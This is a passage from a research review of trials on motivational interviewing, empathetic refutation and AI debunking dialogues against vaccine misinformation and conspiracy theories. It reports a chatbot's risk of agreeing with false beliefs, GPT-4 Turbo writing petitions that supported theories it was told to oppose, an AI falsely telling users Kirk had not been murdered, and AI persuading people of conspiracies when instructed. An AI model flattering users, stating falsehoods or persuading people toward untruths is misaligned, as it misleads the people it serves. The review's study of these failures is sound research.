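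Most of the mothers completed both surveys on the same day, and all knew whether they had talked to a midwife. Someone who has just spent half an hour with a kind professional may give the answers the professional would like. Verger and colleagues acknowledge this, but mention preliminary results from seven months later that show an effect of the same size.

The conversations do seem to have produced rapport, as 96% of the mothers who had one said it was respectful of their views on vaccination. But the trial can't show whether the rapport caused the results. The midwives also spent more time with each mother than it takes to read a leaflet, and they could use a 66-page guide to answer her own questions. A blunt midwife with the same guide and half hour might have done as well, or much worse.

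### Training the staff at veterans' hospitals

The largest trial found no clear effect. In *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention*, Seal, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned ten US veterans' health facilities to offer their staff training in the method or to continue as usual. Over the following year, 38.9% of patients at the facilities offering training had a COVID-19 vaccination, compared with 34.4% at the others. The training facilities' rate had already been 2.9 percentage points higher the year before. After adjustment, the odds of vaccination were 1.16 times as high with the training (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.50).

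The result is less precise than readers might expect from a trial of 338,718 patients, because the researchers randomised ten facilities rather than individual patients. A few local differences between facilities could hide a real effect or create a false one. The interval is compatible with a slight fall in vaccination and with a substantial rise, so the trial did not show that the training was useless.

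It is even weaker evidence about the conversation itself. Seal and colleagues point out that the training could raise vaccination rates only if the facilities ran it properly, staff attended, those staff brought up vaccines with patients and used the method well, and the patients agreed. Suppose half the staff attended, half of those used the method, and they used it with a third of their patients. One patient in twelve would then have had the conversation. If it raised vaccination among those patients by 12 percentage points, the rate for the whole facility would rise by only one point.

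The real numbers are unknown because the researchers never measured what the staff did. They trained 1,575 people in online sessions that lasted from 10 minutes to two hours. Few people came to the optional monthly practice sessions, and in separate interviews some staff said they struggled to fit the method into ordinary appointments. The French midwives, by contrast, had days of training and feedback on their own recordings.

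The trial also started late, in February 2022, when nearly 80% of the patients had completed their first course of vaccination and the rest were probably firm in their refusal. Seal and colleagues note that motivational interviewing works less well on people with little ambivalence. The trial was a fair test of whether a busy health system gains much from brief optional training during a pandemic. But to test the conversation itself, the researchers would have had to assign patients to have it and confirm from recordings that it took place.

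### What the trials leave unmeasured

These trials measured general hesitancy, intentions or vaccinations, and none reports how many people stopped believing a particular false claim. *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes* (Ann and Baumann, 2023) reviewed 39 studies. Six of them, including two of the Quebec studies, tested ways to change minds or behaviour, and none of the six used a validated measure of attitudes.

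In the 2011 trial of messages to American parents, the correction weakened a false belief but also reduced some parents' intention to vaccinate. Motivational interviewing could do the opposite and raise vaccination without correcting the belief. A health service might reasonably accept that result, but someone who asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism needs a correct answer, whatever they decide to do.

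The method also depends on ambivalence about a decision. A hesitant parent usually wants to protect the child from disease, and the counsellor can draw on that wish. Someone who thinks that astronauts never landed on the Moon has no decision to make and may have no doubts, so there is little change talk to draw out. The counsellor could still listen respectfully and ask permission to present evidence, but any change of mind would then depend mostly on the evidence.

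The trials also don't separate the effect of empathy from that of information, because none of them compares the interview with an equally long conversation that gives the same facts plainly. (Santoro and colleagues used a similar comparison to isolate the effect of listening in an experiment on persuasion.) The benefit of motivational interviewing may therefore come from time and tailored facts, which a chatbot can also provide without empathy.

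### Adding an explicit correction

In *The empathetic refutational interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions*, the psychologists Holford, Schmid and colleagues (2024) adapt motivational interviewing for health professionals who meet false arguments against vaccines. Their version keeps the empathy and requires the professional to correct the false claim. The professional first asks open questions to draw out the patient's concerns, then affirms the patient's motives without endorsing the misinformation, then explains why the claim is wrong, and finally gives facts about the vaccine.

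The affirmation and the refutation both depend on what the psychologists call an attitude root, the underlying reason a false claim appeals to someone. A patient may say that doctors hide the link between vaccines and autism because drug companies pay them. The root is distrust of people with money at stake. A doctor might reply, "It's sensible to ask who profits from a medicine, and drug companies have hidden bad results before. But researchers who don't work for the manufacturers have looked for a link with autism in several countries and haven't found one." The doctor has agreed with something true, and the patient can give up the claim about autism while remaining suspicious of drug companies.

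Holford, Schmid and colleagues tested the steps in four online experiments, in which 2,545 people, most of them opposed to vaccination or undecided, judged a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient. According to *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025), hesitant participants trusted the doctor more and were more open to further discussion after an empathetic refutation than after one tailored to the same root without empathy. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of warmth, but the results concern trust and openness rather than belief. Fasce and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that refutation without empathy can change beliefs even though patients are less satisfied with it. A doctor or developer who judged corrections by satisfaction alone would therefore underrate those without empathy.

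Fasce and colleagues then compared the two methods in real consultations in Romania. Ten family doctors took a six-hour course in motivational interviewing, ten took one in the refutational interview, and ten had no training. Each was to talk to at least ten patients hesitant about the flu vaccine or the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer. There were 334 patients in all. Willingness to be vaccinated rose by an average of 1.79 points after refutational interviews, 1.26 after motivational ones and 0.43 after consultations with untrained doctors.

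These raw gains exaggerate the difference, because patients in the refutational group were the least willing at the start and had the most room to rise. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between individual doctors, neither method had a significant effect on attitudes to vaccines. Only the refutational interview significantly increased willingness. Motivational interviewing significantly increased booked appointments, by 34 percentage points over the untrained group, while the refutational interview's 28-point increase was not significant. These increases are close enough that the trial gives little reason to prefer either method. The doctors also chose their groups by which training day suited them, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

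Patients whose doctors refuted false claims were no less satisfied than the other patients. With only ten doctors in each group, the trial could have missed a small difference, but it found no sign that explicit correction harmed the relationship.

The researchers also interviewed the doctors, and one who had trained in motivational interviewing described no longer contradicting patients at all: "I always say: 'Yes, it's true.'" The doctor would then suggest that there was another side and that the patient probably had some slightly wrong information. Motivational interviewing does not require endorsing false claims, but this doctor had started to do so while learning to be warm, which is the mistake that developers fear from a warm chatbot. Some of the doctors also compared both methods to sales techniques, and a skilled listener can indeed steer people towards falsehoods too.

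Teaching people to affirm seems easier than teaching them to correct. In *A randomized controlled trial of empathetic refutational learning*, 167 health professionals in the UK and Finland read example conversations that used the refutational interview, while another 180 received a standard fact-based approach. The first group then used more affirmations in their replies than the second, but they did not correct misconceptions more often and found false arguments just as hard to refute.

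Live practice may work better, but the evidence is limited. In the first of two British pilots by Holford and colleagues, 61 health professionals, nearly all nurses, took either an hour of refutational training with role play or an existing hour-long module on the same kind of conversation. Both groups felt much better prepared to answer false claims afterwards, and they did not differ significantly. The pilot measured participants' confidence but not their conversations, so it can't show whether either group corrected patients more often.

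### Chatbots built on the method

A chatbot avoids some of the problems of the veterans' trial, because a developer can build the method into every conversation and no one has to find time for training. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of such a chatbot, called Auricle, with 177 adults in Hong Kong who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. For five weeks, 91 of them worked through a weekly online lesson and then discussed it with Auricle. The other 86 received links to government web pages.

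The chatbot did not significantly reduce hesitancy, the trial's main outcome. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean less hesitancy, the average rose by 1.6 points in the chatbot group and stayed level in the other group. Readiness for another vaccination, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 2.7 to 4.5 with the chatbot and from 2.4 to 3.1 without it. The difference between the groups was just large enough to be statistically significant, and was no longer significant three months later. *A Theory and Evidence-Based Artificial Intelligence-Driven Motivational Digital Assistant* reported more encouraging results from an earlier pilot with 12 people, whose confidence about vaccines rose significantly.

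The conversation may have contributed little even to the gain in readiness. The comparison group had neither the chatbot nor the five lessons, one of which dealt with myths about the vaccines and another with the government's efforts during the pandemic. Most participants had already had three doses, often because an employer or the government required them. Infections had also fallen, which no style of conversation could change, and some participants said in interviews that they saw no need for another dose now that the worst was over.

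Auricle also responded poorly to what participants said. Its developers had structured the dialogues in advance, and one participant complained that they were long, repetitive and seemed stuck in a loop. Another pointed out that it couldn't respond to anything outside its set subject. A chatbot based on a large language model would do better on both counts, but it could also agree with a false belief because it composes its own replies, which a scripted program is unlikely to do. The Hong Kong trial therefore can't show whether a language model would stay truthful while using the method.

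Other developers have automated the method with even less conversation. In *Mobile Health–Based Motivational Interviewing to Promote SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination in Rural Adults*, Braun, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe a planned pilot with 60 unvaccinated adults in rural Oklahoma. They plan to compare one session with a human counsellor, four such sessions, and a phone app that sends a few tailored messages a day. They concede that the app does not allow the two-way communication that is a hallmark of motivational interviewing, so a poor result for the app would not be evidence against a chatbot that can hold a conversation.

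A developer who wanted a language model to use either method would have to adapt the rule about asking permission before sharing information. A user who asks whether vaccines cause autism has already given permission, so asking for it would only delay the answer. The rule makes more sense when a user mentions the false belief in passing, perhaps while describing a sleepless night with a new baby. Even then, the model could offer sympathy and a one-sentence correction in the same reply, then ask whether the user wants to hear more.

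The developer would have to count affirmations, corrections and endorsements separately to find out whether the model was following the method or merely flattering people. The count of corrections matters most, because the health professionals who learned from written examples became more affirming but didn't correct people more often. A model trained on similar examples might do the same.

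## Trials of debunking dialogues with AI

In a debunking dialogue, an AI answers a person's stated reasons for a false belief with counterevidence. It starts in its first reply without asking permission, whereas a counsellor trained in motivational interviewing would ask first. Researchers have tested these dialogues mainly on conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people.

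In most of the trials, a few minutes of argument with an AI considerably lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists would expect a smaller effect, because they think people adopt these theories to meet emotional needs, such as feeling in control or belonging to a group, and that evidence therefore does little to change their minds. On that view, an AI would have to attend to those needs before its facts could do any good. Because the AI was also polite while it argued, the trials can't show what the politeness added.

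### How a dialogue works

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, Science, September 2024) introduced the procedure. American adults recruited online described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had convinced them. For example, a participant might write that the US government blew up the World Trade Center, and cite as evidence that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel.

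GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each answer into one sentence. It was instructed to word the sentence as a claim the participant would accept, and not to call it a conspiracy theory. The person in the example would see something like "The US government destroyed the World Trade Center with explosives" and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

The survey software then gave the model this sentence, the rating and the participant's reasons, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the theory. The model might agree that jet fuel can't melt steel, then explain that steel loses about half its strength at 600°C, so the columns could fail without melting. If the participant replied that a nearby building also fell without being hit by a plane, the model would address that next. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the participant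 rated the same sentence again.

Four in ten participants were in a control group and talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. This comparison was needed because the analysis included only people who had rated their theory at 50 or above, and regression to the mean would lower their ratings somewhat anyway. Confidence in the control group fell by about 1% in the first experiment and 3% in the second.

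### Size, duration and accuracy

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The debunking group lost roughly 20% of its initial confidence in both experiments. In the first, its average fell from about 84 to about 66. Most of the group still thought their theory more likely true than false, but about 27% ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group.

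The standardized effects, 1.15 and 0.79, look very large beside those of most earlier corrections, but the selection of participants inflates them. Ratings that all start above 50 have a smaller standard deviation than ratings from the whole population.

The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in their beliefs since the end of the conversation. The effects of short corrective texts usually fade faster. About a third of the participants had dropped out by the two-month survey, but even if they had all returned to their old beliefs, around two thirds of the effect would have remained.

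The dialogues had less effect on the people most attached to their theories. Among participants who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by only 5.8 points more than in the control group. People who already trusted AI and public institutions changed their minds more than others. This fits the argument that trust gives a correction more weight, but nobody varied trust experimentally, and trusting people may differ from others in many ways.

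To check the AI's accuracy, Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims it had made in conversations about 11 kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. This is a good result for the model, although the claims come from a tiny share of the conversations.

GPT-4 Turbo did much worse on a different task in the same project. The researchers asked it to write petitions opposing participants' theories, to see whether people would sign them. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a petition calling for more government openness about aliens. When other people judged 404 of the petitions, most raters agreed that a petition opposed the theory in only 49% of cases, and the researchers discarded the measure. Telling the model to oppose a false belief did not reliably stop it from writing something a believer could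 sign.

### The correction to the original paper

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while a journal investigates. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan reports that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the analysis code, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. As a result, outsiders had struggled to reproduce some of the paper's figures.

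The manuscript's abstract gives the number of conspiracy believers as 2,190, but the two samples in its methods section, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327.

The authors had reported the problems to Science themselves a month before the notice. They sent a corrected analysis and said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

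A new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released on 29 September 2026, contains corrected data for 748 screened participants from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second. The main analyses use the 2,044 participants, out of 2,094, who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The reduction in belief is still about 20%. *Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction by early December 2026, so the point estimates above, which come from the original analysis, are provisional.

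The errors are embarrassing for a paper that had won a major prize four months before the notice, but they don't seem to threaten its main result. Removing some spliced rows and applying the screening rules consistently matters less because the original effect was not close to zero.

Replications by other teams would be more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original authors. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, whose early experiments made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no sample sizes or effects for these experiments, so it's hard to judge how much they add. The two large extensions below share several authors with the original paper, but they use new data and other companies' models, so they show that the effect doesn't depend on the faulty dataset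 or on GPT-4 Turbo.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

People might defend a conspiracy theory harder when it is tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 American adults who each believed at least one such theory. Some believed that Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events, and others that historians have exaggerated the Holocaust. The AI was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

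The dialogues lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a conversation about working from home, which is close to the effects in the original experiments. A third group talked about working from home and then read a short message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this message did.

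The message also tests whether participants were merely trying to please the researchers. Those who read it could guess the hoped-for answer as easily as those who argued with the AI, yet their ratings fell only about 4 points more than the control group's. Most of the effect therefore came from something in the conversation. Calling a belief false and dangerous without explaining why did little to lower the ratings.

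The original instructions to the AI didn't mention sycophancy, but these told it not to be "obsequious or sycophantic", to focus on facts rather than scolding, and to make the strongest case it could. They also told it not to assume that a definitive argument would alienate people. So the designers were more worried about too much deference than too little warmth. The dialogues worked about as well as before. Claude may have been courteous without being told to, so this isn't evidence that a cold AI would have done equally well.

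Tailoring probably mattered in this trial because people gave such varied reasons. Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges a plot to replace white populations, 60% came from only one person each, so a standard leaflet would have missed most of the claims.

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered the questions again. Average belief in the debunking group was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it, and 70.3 at the follow-up. Ratings in the control group had also drifted down, and the researchers estimate that about half of the original effect remained. The effect was less durable than the original paper reported, but still large for one short conversation.

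The dialogues did not change participants' average opinion of Jews. But among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable opinion, ratings improved by 7.3 points more than in the control group, on a 100-point scale. Programmes against prejudice often try to build empathy, whereas this AI mostly disputed factual claims.

### Theories about events still in the news

An AI can draw on decades of published rebuttals when someone says the Moon landings were fake, but it has no such literature for a new rumour, which can do damage quickly. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, gives the example of the 2020 claim that 5G phone masts were spreading the coronavirus, which led to scores of arson attacks.

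Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran two trials soon after attacks on American political figures. The first began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the shooting. The second began six days after the activist Charlie Kirk's murder in September 2025 and included 1,042 people. The researchers used two versions of Google's Gemini. Because both attacks happened after the models were trained, the researchers added a summary of the news reports to the models' instructions.

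Half of the participants discussed their own theory with the AI, a quarter debated cats versus dogs with it, and a quarter read a fact sheet with 15 sourced points about the attack. In the Trump trial, discussing the theory lowered belief in it by 7.0 points more than the pet debate did and 5.6 points more than the fact sheet did. In the Kirk trial, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. The fact sheet therefore lowered belief by only about a point more than the pet debate did.

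In the Kirk trial, the dialogue again did better than the fact sheet on the broader question of whether there had been any cover-up or conspiracy. In the Trump trial, the dialogue's 3.2-point advantage narrowly missed statistical significance.

The dialogue differed from the fact sheet in several ways, any of which could explain why it worked better. It lasted about seven minutes, dealt with the participant's own theory and let them object. The sheet was the same for every reader and might not mention the detail that had made a particular reader suspicious. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that facts matter less than a friendly conversation.

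The effects were about half the size of the original ones, perhaps because the AI had less evidence to offer. Little was known about Trump's attacker, and in that trial the AI relied less on facts than in dialogues about older theories. It spent more time asking questions, recommending reliable sources and explaining why missing information is not evidence of a plot. Counsellors also use patience and open questions, but here the AI used them to support an argument about evidence.

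The AI was also less reliable about new events. In 34 conversations in the Kirk trial, it was supposed to correct people's beliefs but wrongly told them that Kirk had not been murdered, even though his murder had been widely reported. The researchers kept these conversations in their main analysis, and removing them did not substantially change the immediate results.

The longer-term results are mixed. Two months after the first Trump shooting, police caught another gunman on Trump's property. People who had discussed the first attack with the AI were less likely than other participants to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. In the Kirk trial, however, the dialogue had no significant effect on later suspicions about a shooting at a Michigan church. It did seem to reduce belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points a month later, but the estimate fell to 2.3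 points and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

### A small trial with almost no change

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025) reports much less encouraging results. For this University of Maryland master's thesis, 25 people who had supported Trump in 2020 and believed fraud had affected the election talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Fifteen discussed the election and ten discussed their favourite kind of music. In the election group, average confidence rose by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the median change was zero.

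With 15 people, the average could easily be off by about 8 points in either direction. In the original experiments, belief in theories about the 2020 election fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group, with a confidence interval from 5.5 to 15.7. A real effect of 6 or 7 points would be consistent with both results. Such dialogues also seem able to reduce belief in election fraud. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found that the dialogues reduced confidence in fraud claims among 1,802 Republicans.

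The chatbot in Conway's trial was instructed to start by building trust, showing empathy and validating the participant's concerns. It was to avoid challenging the belief directly in the first round and to introduce evidence gently in the second. This approach is closer to motivational interviewing than to Costello and colleagues' method, and nearly the opposite of telling an AI to make the strongest case it can.

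Several participants noticed the lack of evidence. One complained that "AI only asked me questions" and never offered any facts to consider, and another said that the chatbot had not challenged their views with any evidence. A third called the conversation "emotionally manipulative" and compared it to a police interrogation, so the attempt at warmth did not necessarily produce rapport.

Conway blames the missing evidence partly on the chatbot's failure to follow its instructions to provide some. Two rounds of careful sympathy may also have left little room for correction. But this trial differed from the others in its participants, software and very small size too, so it can only suggest that explanation.

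### Paid participants and an AI told to disagree

The researchers paid nearly everyone in these trials to finish a survey, but some people still left. In the Trump trial, 32 people quit during or after the debunking dialogue, roughly 8% of that group, compared with under 2% of those who debated cats and dogs. The researchers counted people who quit as having kept their beliefs. In the Kirk trial, both rates were between 2% and 3%, so it's unclear how often disagreement drives people away.

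Unpaid users are harder to keep in a conversation. After the Science paper appeared, the researchers opened a public version of the chatbot, DebunkBot. Dollman (2025) examined its visitors' records in *Debunkbot Analysis*. The site attracted more than 30,000 people in about four months, but the great majority left without completing a conversation. Many were probably curious. Of those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain.

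The 17% whose ratings rose are weak evidence of backfire, because some people's ratings rise even without a correction and there was no control group for comparison. The visitors were also an unusual sample of conspiracy believers, since most were Democrats and more had doctorates than had only finished high school. And they had chosen to argue with a chatbot called DebunkBot. Someone who mentions a conspiracy theory while asking an ordinary chatbot for travel advice has not agreed to a debate, so rapport might matter more in that case.

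Ordinary chatbots also lack an instruction to change the user's mind. In these trials, the developers had decided in advance that the AI should disagree, so its tendency to please the user had little effect. We can learn from the results what happens when an AI corrects people, but very little about how often it would do so without that instruction.

The instruction also creates a problem, because it applies whether or not the belief is false. When Dollman tried the site with the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which investigators have not settled, the bot argued against it. In the second of the original experiments, about 1% of participants named conspiracies that had really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments, and the AI did not significantly reduce their belief. That is reassuring, but there were too few of these participants to support a firm conclusion.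 *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers reverse the instruction and tell an AI to argue for a conspiracy theory, it can persuade people of that too.

### The part played by courtesy

Dollman quotes the opening lines of three replies from DebunkBot. In one, DebunkBot writes "I understand your point" about how close the Wuhan laboratory was to the first outbreak, and calls it natural to question such coincidences. In another, it praises the user's candour. These lines validate the user's suspicion without endorsing the theory, which DebunkBot then argues against. Dollman found the tone "a little too faux-friendly" and suspected that many conspiracy believers would find it patronising.

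Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify the persuasive techniques in its own conversations. It rated evidence-based alternative explanations as "extensively" used in 83% of conversations, and expressions of understanding and appeals to common ground as only "moderately" used in most. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI persuaded people mainly with evidence.

The label "moderate" is misleading, however, because the instructions defined it as a technique "used repeatedly or with clear emphasis". The AI was therefore considerate in most conversations, and more than once. Nobody systematically checked these classifications against human judgement, and the researchers warn that they may not be valid. Even a perfect count would show only how often the AI used each technique, but a single sympathetic sentence at the start might determine whether someone reads the rest.

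None of the trials compares a polite dialogue with a plain one that makes the same argument. The group that read a bare warning about antisemitic theories got neither courtesy nor evidence, and the group that read the fact sheet got evidence but no courtesy, tailoring or chance to reply. Courtesy may therefore have made the dialogues more effective, made no difference, or put some people off. The trials do show that an AI can be courteous and still correct people firmly, at least when its instructions require the correction. *Just the facts* began to address whether courtesy helps by testing eight versions of the dialogue.

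## Experiments that vary rapport

Hardly any experiments have given two groups of people with a false belief the same evidence and built rapport with only one group. Several teams have run similar experiments by adding good listening, removing courtesy, changing whom people thought they were talking to, or adding praise and emojis. In most of these experiments, people changed their minds about as much without the extra rapport as with it. But many were too small to rule out a benefit of a few points, and they mostly involved people who were paid to finish.

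### Listening and stories in conversations between people

In deep canvassing, a campaigner asks a voter for their views, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories with them. In theory, the listening makes people less defensive about admitting they were wrong.

*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters. In the first experiment, some canvassers used only arguments about unauthorised immigrants, and others combined the same arguments with listening and stories. The arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or policy views. The fuller conversations reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, although the standardized effect was only 0.08. The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, produced effects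 of 0.08 and 0.04. In one, some canvassers showed a video of other people's stories, and in the other, canvassers talked to voters by phone.

The first experiment can't show whether the listening or the stories made the difference, because the canvassers added both at once. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately. Professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration, for about ten minutes each. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening. If listening makes people more open to persuasion, the story should have changed more minds when the canvasser also listened well.

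The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the effect was still present five weeks later, but it was just as large without the good listening. The listening made participants think better of the canvasser and give the conversation more thought, so it apparently built rapport, but it didn't measurably increase persuasion. This suggests that the stories produced most of the effect in the earlier canvassing experiments.

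Santoro and colleagues measured attitudes toward a group of people and toward policies, which may respond differently from beliefs about facts. They also compared excellent listening with its absence, so their experiment didn't test what happens when a persuader is rude.

Other psychologists have studied the wording of disagreement. Kalla and Broockman cite laboratory work, including a 2010 paper by Chen, Minson and Tormala, as evidence that respectful listening makes people less defensive. Minson, Michael Yeomans and others later studied what they call conversational receptiveness, which includes acknowledging the other person's view, hedging one's own claims and pointing out areas of agreement. In experiments they published in 2020, people preferred to work with writers who used such wording and rated their messages more persuasive. But someone can find a message persuasive without changing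 their mind. Santoro and colleagues' participants thought better of canvassers who listened well, but the listening did not move them further towards the canvassers' views.

### Eight versions of a debunking dialogue

The psychologists who introduced the debunking dialogue in 2024 later tested which parts of it are necessary. *Just the facts* reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 1,290 people to one of eight versions of a three-round conversation with GPT-4. The baseline version closely followed the original procedure. Each of the others changed one feature, usually by removing it, to test whether the debunking would still work.

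| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, 0–100 scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Inform-only | The AI was to give accurate information, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | The AI was to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate in which each side tries to persuade the other | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
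| Open aim | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| General statement | The statement participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No evidence | The AI was to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

The first experiment had no control group. In the second, belief in the control group fell by 1.4 points, so perhaps a point or so of each fall in the table would have happened anyway.

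The researchers measured rapport by having another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasive techniques, then combining the ratings into five scores, including one for rapport. A message scored high on rapport if it validated the person, found shared values and attended to the feelings behind their belief. The inform-only messages scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport than the baseline messages, and the concise ones scored 1.12 lower. When told to be brief, GPT-4 kept most of its evidence but cut much of the courtesy. The no-evidence messages scored about the same on rapport as the baseline.

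Belief therefore fell at least as much in the two versions with much less rapport as in the baseline. It fell far less in the version that kept the rapport but not the evidence. In that version, the AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. In 91% of its first messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as victims of the September 11 attacks. It also used many more stories and analogies than in the baseline, but it made an average of only 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

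The researchers also looked for a link between rapport and belief change across four of the versions (baseline, inform-only, concise and no evidence), holding the version and the other four scores constant. A rapport score one standard deviation higher went with 0.11 points less belief change, with an interval from 2.19 points less to 1.86 points more. By comparison, an evidence score one standard deviation higher went with 4.85 points more belief change, and a score for citing sources and experts one standard deviation higher went with 3.24 points more. These are correlations, so they could hide a real benefit of rapport if, for example, GPT-4 was more considerate towards people who seemed especially attached to their theories.

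Participants whose belief had fallen mostly said they were persuaded by facts and logic that addressed their own claims. However, the survey asked what they found persuasive about "the AI's comments", which invites an answer about content. Someone who listened because the AI seemed respectful might not have mentioned this or even been aware of it.

The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether the AI could lower belief without a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message from the AI that answered the participant's reasons. After adjustment for starting beliefs and for the fall in the control group, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%).

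A single message can't build rapport over several turns, but it can still open with a sympathetic sentence. GPT-5.2 wrote the message under nearly the same instructions as the dialogue, so the result is better evidence about the value of conversation than the value of warmth.

The single message did much better than the fact sheets that Costello and colleagues tested on theories about recent attacks. Tailoring may explain much of the gap, although the beliefs were also different. To tailor a message, an AI has to understand what the person wrote, but it may not have to make them feel heard.

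### What the eight versions could have missed

Each comparison with the baseline could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. For the inform-only version, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.7 points worse than the baseline to 4.9 points better. If courtesy added 3 points to the effect of a correction, the researchers would probably have missed it.

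Three points could be enough to determine which style a developer should choose. In the invented example of two chatbots, a gain of only two points per correction offset the warm chatbot's extra endorsements.

The versions with less rapport also differed from the baseline in other ways. The inform-only AI had no instruction to persuade, and a slightly larger share of its claims were specific facts (53% compared with 48%). Those facts, or the more neutral aim, might have made up for the lost courtesy. The concise AI still aimed to persuade, but it used half as many words and made a third fewer claims, and people may prefer short replies. But the two versions differed from the baseline in different ways, and both did at least as well as it did. Across the two, the average fall was 12.8 points, nearly 2 points more than in the baseline. Ordinary courtesy therefore seems unlikely to have a large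 benefit.

The researchers never raised rapport above the baseline. GPT-4 is polite by default, and they told participants in all eight versions that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The experiment can therefore show the effect of making a courteous AI more businesslike, but not the effect of making it unusually warm. They didn't test a rude AI either. Participants in the debate version expected an opponent, but the AI had the same instructions as in the baseline.

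Trust in AI could still affect how well the dialogue works. The researchers combined their second experiment with the two original ones, 2,594 people in total. For each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, the dialogue lowered belief by about 2 points more. Even among people with fairly low trust, it lowered belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. The researchers measured trust before the conversation, so the result doesn't show that a friendly reply can create it.

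### Sounding human and being taken for one

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The model used either a neutral or a human-like style, and some participants thought they were talking to an AI while others thought they were talking to an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims. Neither the style nor the label made a significant difference.

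A human-like style is not necessarily warm. A different team adapted this experiment's style instructions and printed its version in the supplement to *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*. In that version, the model must not compliment the reader's views, summarise them, or open with a phrase such as "I see where you're coming from". It must go straight to its counterarguments and make the occasional spelling mistake, like an expert in a hurry. These instructions rule out much of what Yeomans and Minson call receptiveness. The human-like AI in the original experiment was about as effective as the neutral one, and if its instructions were similar, it was probably colder.

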